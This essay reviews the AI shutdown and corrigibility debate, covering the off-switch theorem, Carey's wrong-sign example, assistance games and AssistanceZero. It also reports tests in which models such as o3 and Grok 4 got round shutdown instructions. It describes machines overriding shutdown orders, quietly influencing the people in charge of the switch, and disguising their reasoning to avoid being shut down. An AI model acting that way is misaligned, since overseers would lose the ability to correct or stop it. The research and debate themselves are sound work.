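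Russell and Yudkowsky were measuring error differently. Russell's 0.1% is a loss in how well things turn out for people, so it is small by definition. Yudkowsky's missing line of code is a small error in the rule, which can cause a very large loss. Neither offered evidence about how often it would. Alexander declined to judge between them, but he thought Russell's arguments would hold unless the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no one could correct, in which case Yudkowsky's would. MIRI has kept its view. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which draws on online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, argues that intelligence usually implies incorrigibility.

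### Checking both positions against the theorem

Under the off-switch theorem, Robbie has a positive incentive to wait for Harriet only if it thinks its action could turn out worse than shutdown. In the table above, resisting and learning scores 40 more than shutdown if either U₂ or U₃ is true. Robbie has no hypothesis on which this scores less, so its incentive to wait is the smaller of 40 and 0, which is 0.

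The theorem supports Yudkowsky when an action is favourable under every hypothesis about Harriet's preferences. A perfectly rational Harriet would never stop such an action, so when the real Harriet reaches for the switch, Robbie must conclude that she is making a mistake and that it would do better to override her.

Now give Robbie the kind of prior that Russell has in mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that it has misread people so badly that continuing would be 200 worse than shutdown, and a 95% chance that continuing would be 40 better. Continuing without asking is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 200 = 28. If Harriet gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in either case, asking her is worth

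0.95 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 33.2,

so Robbie asks. If she says no, the probability that it has misread people rises from 5% to about 32%, continuing has an expected value of about −37, and Robbie stops. This is the behaviour Russell predicts, and it depends on a hypothesis that the paperclip example leaves out.

Russell's machine keeps learning, however. Suppose that further evidence lowers the 5% to 0.1%. Harriet's refusal now raises it only to about 0.9%, continuing is still worth about 38, and Robbie ignores her. That is the right decision if Robbie has interpreted the evidence correctly. But if its model of how behaviour reveals preferences is wrong, Robbie may have become confident in a falsehood, and Harriet's veto no longer stops it when it should. Robbie therefore needs a correct rule for interpreting evidence as well as a prior that includes the truth. Ryan Carey has constructed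 cases in which such an error leads a machine to ignore a shutdown command.

### A request to stop as evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that many arguments about shutdown underestimate what a machine would learn from being asked to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* considers whether people could stop a machine whose actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Formal arguments that they could not stop it often concern whether, before anyone has asked it to stop, the machine would rather keep running. Thorstad compares this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner says to drop it, the dog would rather do that, and does.

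A request could affect a machine in two ways. First, it is credible evidence that continuing may end in disaster, particularly if people can express how worried they are. Because catastrophes are so harmful, a modest rise in their probability could make the machine want to shut down. Suppose the loss from misreading people in the example above were 10,000 instead of 200. Even the confident Robbie, which started at 0.1%, would now stop when Harriet refused, because a 0.9% chance of losing 10,000 outweighs a gain of 40. Second, a machine that cares about respecting human preferences may dislike ignoring a request, whatever the consequences.

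Thorstad argues that to resist this conclusion, critics would have to assume that machines will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. That is a much stronger assumption than that machines will sometimes fail to do what we want, which they could do without seriously harming us.

Yudkowsky does make the stronger assumption. He holds that every learning rule now available leads far from human values, and that a machine that assigns zero probability to the relevant disaster won't respond to a request, however large the disaster or loud the request. But Thorstad is right that this premise needs its own defence. The Arbital entry says that T "seems likely to be very far" from V for any prior people know how to write down. Its main support is that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal.

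### Whether refusing would be a failure

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that the problem of fully updated deference reduces to the problem of a wrong prior. Suppose the machine's candidate utility functions include the true one, and it refuses to shut down because it believes it can do more for people by continuing. If the belief is correct, shutdown would be bad for people by their own standards. If it is incorrect, the machine has made a mistake, and more capable machines should make fewer mistakes. The other difficulty Vendrov sees is competition, since developers may select machines for getting things done over having accurate beliefs. He concludes that critics should focus on the prior and on the competitive disadvantage of staying well calibrated, but he doesn't conclude that Russell's approach will work.

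Vendrov's argument depends on the machine being able to recognise its mistakes. But the rule its designers gave it for learning human values partly determines what it counts as a mistake about them. If that rule is wrong, a more intelligent machine may apply it more accurately and still reach the wrong answer.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the argument succeeds but applies more narrowly than people often suppose. Many researchers value corrigibility because it might keep people safe even if no one works out how to teach a machine human values. Making the machine uncertain about those values doesn't remove the need to teach them. Once it has taken in the evidence, safety depends on whether its learning procedure would reach the right answer given unlimited data, and designing such a procedure is the hard problem these researchers hoped to avoid.

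But a machine may be useful long before it reaches the limit. Christiano, after a conversation with Russell, understood him to hope that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that designers always have a good enough model of people for current machines. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He is less enthusiastic about what it would prevent, because he thinks a machine is very unlikely to kill everyone out of uncertainty about whether people mind. He has more hope for machines that serve their overseers' short-term preferences. Such a machine would switch off when told to because its overseer wants that now, without having to infer from the command that some larger plan is mistaken.

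Shah goes further and questions whether a refusal to shut down would be bad, provided the designers had specified the assistance game correctly. Parents who care about their toddler don't kill themselves because the child, in a rage, wishes them dead. He also doesn't object to a machine that ends up optimising a fixed reward, since people fear fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong. An assistant with a billion years could spend a thousand of them, a millionth of its time, on a single question about what people want. That would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything the assistant did afterwards. A comment in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes the result as "aligned but not corrigible".

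Shah's defence covers only the well-specified case. He regards assistance games as a description of what we want from AI, which leaves open how to build it. He accepts that people have less room for error if they can't switch a machine off. A slightly wrong model of human behaviour might produce a slightly wrong reward and still end in catastrophe, although he doubts that a small error would lead a machine to kill people, because there is so much evidence that they don't want to be killed.

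A machine with the right goal could also take control away from people gently. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a machine with a correct goal of promoting human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could have a reason to make sure that nobody ever used the off switch. It might influence the few people in charge of the switch, with little harm to the welfare of the population as a whole. Those people would keep their formal authority but never exercise it. Shah's toddler is no worse off for lacking a veto over its parents, but adults may want to keep a veto over the machine, and a machine that had learned their preferences would have to take that into account.

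Clark's argument applies to machines that regard their objective as settled, which for Clark includes being sure that they pursue it competently. A machine could know exactly what people want and still expect them to catch its mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote: Robbie might know Harriet's utility function perfectly but lack some fact that she knows, and so choose an action she can see would be disastrous. A machine with complete knowledge of human preferences would therefore still have a reason to defer, as long as people noticed things it missed.

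## Errors in the machine's model of people, and the difficulty of building such a machine

A machine that is uncertain about human preferences can still ignore a shutdown command if its code has a single wrong sign. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, works through an example.

### One wrong sign

A machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The machine has the right prior over θ, and the human can recommend an action.

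In 90% of cases the machine has the correct formula. In the other 10% a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, and no recommendation can change its mind. If the human always gives good advice, the results are:

| Machine's formula | θ | Probability | Machine's choice | Value to the human |
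|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The last row lowers the average by 2.5, to −1.05, so the human would do better without the machine.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, which is worth 0, before the risky action does any damage. This doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it concludes that the order must be a mistake and carries on.

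Hard-coding the machine to obey helps, because the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores the advice. A correct machine then produces a value of 1 and a faulty one produces 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can order a shutdown, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

Adjusting the reward for shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had already found difficult, isn't a reliable fix. Even when the machine would get exactly as much reward for shutting down as for continuing, it will avoid the button for a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

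The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Russell's defenders could answer that the machine should have been uncertain about its formula as well as about θ. Suppose the faulty machine assigned a 10% probability to having the sign wrong, and people gave the wrong order 1% of the time. A shutdown order would then raise the machine's estimate of the probability that continuing is disastrous from 5% to about 84%, and the machine would stop.

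Carey replies that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Engineers will use approximations, which can also contain errors. A check for one kind of error, such as Milli and colleagues' proposed test for missing features, does not protect the machine against other kinds. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified module is correct. The 10% error rate is an assumption, so the example shows that uncertainty can fail in this way but not how often.

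### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Testing might catch a wrong sign, but a wrong assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences is harder to catch, because people often act against their own preferences. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to work out what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete record of what she would do in every situation. He argues that even this is hard. If Harriet makes a losing move at chess, she may have wanted to win and blundered, or she may have wanted to lose. More data about her moves won't show which is true without some assumption about the mistakes she makes. In the extreme case, a perfectly rational person would behave identically to someone with the opposite preferences who always chose what she wanted least, so an error in this assumption could have the same effect as Carey's wrong sign.

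The noisily rational model from the off-switch game assumes that people's mistakes are random, but real mistakes are often systematic. Even a model that predicted these mistakes perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine would still have to decide which parts of people's behaviour to help with and which to correct.

A person may also have no single utility function for the machine to find. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that people want different things at different times, want things without wanting their consequences, and favour something under one description while opposing it under another. He spent a day writing and rewriting his article while cursing the keyboard, but he doubts this shows that he prefers writing and deleting articles. Somebody has to choose rules for handling such conflicts, and some choices would serve him much worse than others.

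Errors in interpretation can make even a cooperative robot uncorrectable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks already stand in a column, and the human and the robot will each add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts 80% confident that the human wants the second shape, but the human wants the first.

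Suppose she puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, and that someone building the second shape alone would be equally likely to start at the side or on top. Its probability for the first shape therefore rises only from 20% to about 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the wrong shape. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, even if the robot believes that she is perfectly rational. A robot that expects her to choose her move as a signal would infer the first shape from the block at the side and complete it.

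Shah's worry about narrow safety margins applies to errors like these. Russell replies that a nearly right model could still serve people well, but his reply covers only errors with small consequences, which excludes the wrong sign in Carey's example.

### Shutdown without uncertainty about preferences

Because of these difficulties, some researchers look for machines that would accept shutdown without needing to understand people first. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the machine incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a shorter run and a longer one, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run longer. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this can reduce performance and that the machine may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

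Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks five objectives in order of priority, which are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that such a machine always waits for the human in a one-step game like Garber and colleagues', and that its probability of failure stays bounded over many steps if it has learned each objective accurately enough. In the file-deletion example, it would ask Harriet about legacy code as well as modern code. If it couldn't tell her which code it had, always asking would leave her average payoff ¾ below that of the best plan. Nayebi also shows that accepting correction doesn't by itself make a machine beneficial. His guarantee of benefit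 requires people to reliably switch the machine off when they should.

Hudson's own method can start from almost any goal. Suppose an AI is heading for a target and might receive a shutdown request on the way. The method first lets the AI refuse such requests without penalty, so a detour to disable them would waste time. It then scores each route by how well the AI predicts it would do if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The AI gets the score immediately, so it gains nothing by surviving to finish the job. It therefore takes the direct route and accepts any request. Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds, and also as a prompt for language models, where it sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. But the method doesn't remove the problem in Carey's last case, because it requires that disrupting the shutdown channel carry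 at least a small penalty.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that designers need to combine uncertainty about human preferences with incomplete preferences and a strict ranking. They mean the human's incomplete preferences, whereas Thornley means the machine's. The ranking covers shutdown instructions, while uncertainty still governs the machine's deference about the task. A separate rule for shutdown could therefore supplement Russell's principle without replacing it.

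### Whether deep learning leaves room for the principle

Russell's second principle specifies how a machine should reason, but developers of modern AI don't write the program that does the reasoning. They choose a measure of success, and training adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Alexander, explaining MIRI's view, sees no natural place in this process to insert uncertainty about human preferences. A network that keeps track of what people might want could behave identically, on every training example, to one that has learned habits that earn the same score. Developers couldn't tell from the score which network they had.

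Russell replied to Alexander that this applies only to AI based purely on deep learning. Future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people program, as some already do. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go, uses a neural network to guide a conventional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in environments they fully understand. But he doubted that this would work for general intelligence, or that anyone knew how to direct such a system at things in the outside world. For instance, if a programmer rewards a machine when a webcam shows paperclips, the machine may learn to control the picture instead of making real paperclips.

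### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, took up the hybrid approach in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for each mistake.

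A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, how promising the situation is, and which action looks best. During training, a search like AlphaZero's uses these estimates to simulate possible futures before choosing an action.

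Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Those designed to maximise reward, which assume that people are nearly rational, predicted real players badly and built too quickly, even though the game had a clear goal. Those that imitated recorded players predicted them well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The team settled on a combination of imitation and planning, using recordings of five people.

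With this simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from about 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, a method also used in an early stage of chatbot training, built about 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

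These results support Russell's claim that designers can build uncertainty about a person's goal into a partly neural system. But every goal is a precise arrangement of blocks in a world that the programmers fully specify, and Yudkowsky had already conceded the point for that kind of setting. The programmed search shaped what the network learned during training, but the assistant performed just as well when the team then turned the search off and let the network choose actions directly. The original objection therefore applies again when designers want to know whether the network still reasons about the person's goal.

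Two papers from July 2026 approach the problem mathematically. One, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, studies a human and an assistant who play many short rounds. The paper gives algorithms that guarantee the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

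The guarantee requires the human to follow a set algorithm too, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had considered infeasible. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas an assistant in ordinary life would often have to infer whether it had helped. Learning can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Extending the results to long interactions, or to assistants with private information, remains an open problem.

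Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm finds an exact solution, but only for games in which the human can signal any goal without losing reward. Its running time also grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, so it couldn't go through Minecraft's 10^400 possible goals one by one.

### Language models and shutdown

Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce those they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method discourages a model from asking what a user wants, because it doesn't encourage the model to stay uncertain. The method may also reward deception, because raters can mistake a bad answer for a good one.

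Language models could instead be trained in assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions, and less incentive to fool the user, because the judge would be given the real task. This is still a proposal, and the judge's errors would be a new source of misspecification.

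After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, Russell said "I think it's about time" in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because he thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and leave it to run on its own. This fits his second principle, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference.

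Thorstad summarises an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) of Palisade Research tested whether 13 current models resist shutdown. They gave each model a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

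Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up and attributed the resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when the user warned it that it might have to shut down. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even after the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

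The resistance is therefore weak evidence of a desire to survive and better evidence for the coffee argument, in which a machine avoids shutdown because it has a job to finish. A reader commenting on the DeepMind post argued that explicit instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and that developers can't write an instruction for every case.

All of these models date from 2025. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Either tendency could make models harder to switch off, even if they don't value their own survival.

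None of these developers built their models on Russell's principle, so their models' resistance or compliance neither refutes nor confirms it. DeepMind's result does suggest that uncertainty about what the user wants isn't enough to make a model defer. Gemini's written reasoning showed doubt about which instruction took priority, yet it often tried to save its work or submit its answers. However, nobody was available to clarify the instructions, and the reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A direct test would require a person to try to stop an assistant trained in an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues have trained such an assistant, but players in their Minecraft game have no way to switch it off.
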